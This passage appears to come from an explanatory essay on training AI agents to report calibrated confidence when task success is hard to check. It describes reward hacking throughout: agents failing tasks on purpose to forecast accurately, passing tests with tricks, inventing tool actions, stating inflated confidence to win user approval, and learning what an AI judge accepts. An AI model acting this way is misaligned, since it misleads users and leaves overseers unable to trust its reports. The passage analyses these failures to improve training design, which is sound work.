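Another option is to train a separate predictor on the agent's record without changing the agent, as Zhang and colleagues did. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends its scoring rule for training such a predictor but advises against using the rule as an agent's only reward. An agent rewarded only for accurate forecasts could fail every task on purpose and forecast a 0% chance of success.

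### Success that no program can check

All these methods require judging whether each attempt succeeded. Damani and colleagues compared HotpotQA responses with an answer key, and Hathidara's simulated environments indicate whether the task is done. Xuan and colleagues note that long reports and open-ended planning may have no clear test of success.

Training of this kind teaches an agent to estimate its chance of passing the test, which may differ from its chance of doing what the user wanted. For example, an agent tidying a project folder might have a 90% chance of removing the duplicates but only a 54% chance of doing what the user meant. If its training environment checks only whether the duplicates are gone, the agent will learn to state 90%. More training in the same environment won't reveal the difference.

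A model can also pass tests without doing the intended work. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes removing a feature from working software and asking the model to rebuild it, with the software's tests as the reward. The company found that creating such tasks at scale can lead to this kind of reward hacking. If a trick passes the tests 95% of the time, a calibration reward will teach the agent to state 95% confidence. Lambert suspected that a loose check on tool calls was behind o3's invented actions, and such a check would inflate confidence in the same way.

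Designers could write several possible intentions for each request and show the agent only the request, so that it has to allow for doubt about what the user meant. Its confidence would still be wrong for real users if their intentions came in different proportions from those of the simulated users. For example, if 60% of simulated users want duplicates deleted but only 30% of real users do, an agent that assumes a user wants this would be about twice as confident as it should be.

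A real user knows what the repair was meant to do but may approve it before its faults appear. The agent's stated confidence can also influence the user's verdict. Suppose users approve 80% of repairs when the agent states 90% confidence, and 60% of the same repairs when it states 60%. An agent rewarded for approval will learn to state 90% every time. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists training on human feedback, which can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct, as a cause of overconfidence. A developer can remove this incentive by collecting the verdict before showing the user the agent's confidence. Checking a month later whether anyone had to undo the repair would give a better verdict but would delay training.

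A language model can judge work that no program can check, such as written reports, thousands of times a day. An agent trained on these judgments learns to state its chance of satisfying the judge. If the judge passes 90% of good reports and 30% of bad ones, an agent whose reports are good half the time will learn to state 60% confidence. People can correct for the judge's errors by grading a sample themselves, but they have to keep grading new samples because the errors may change as the agent learns what the judge accepts.
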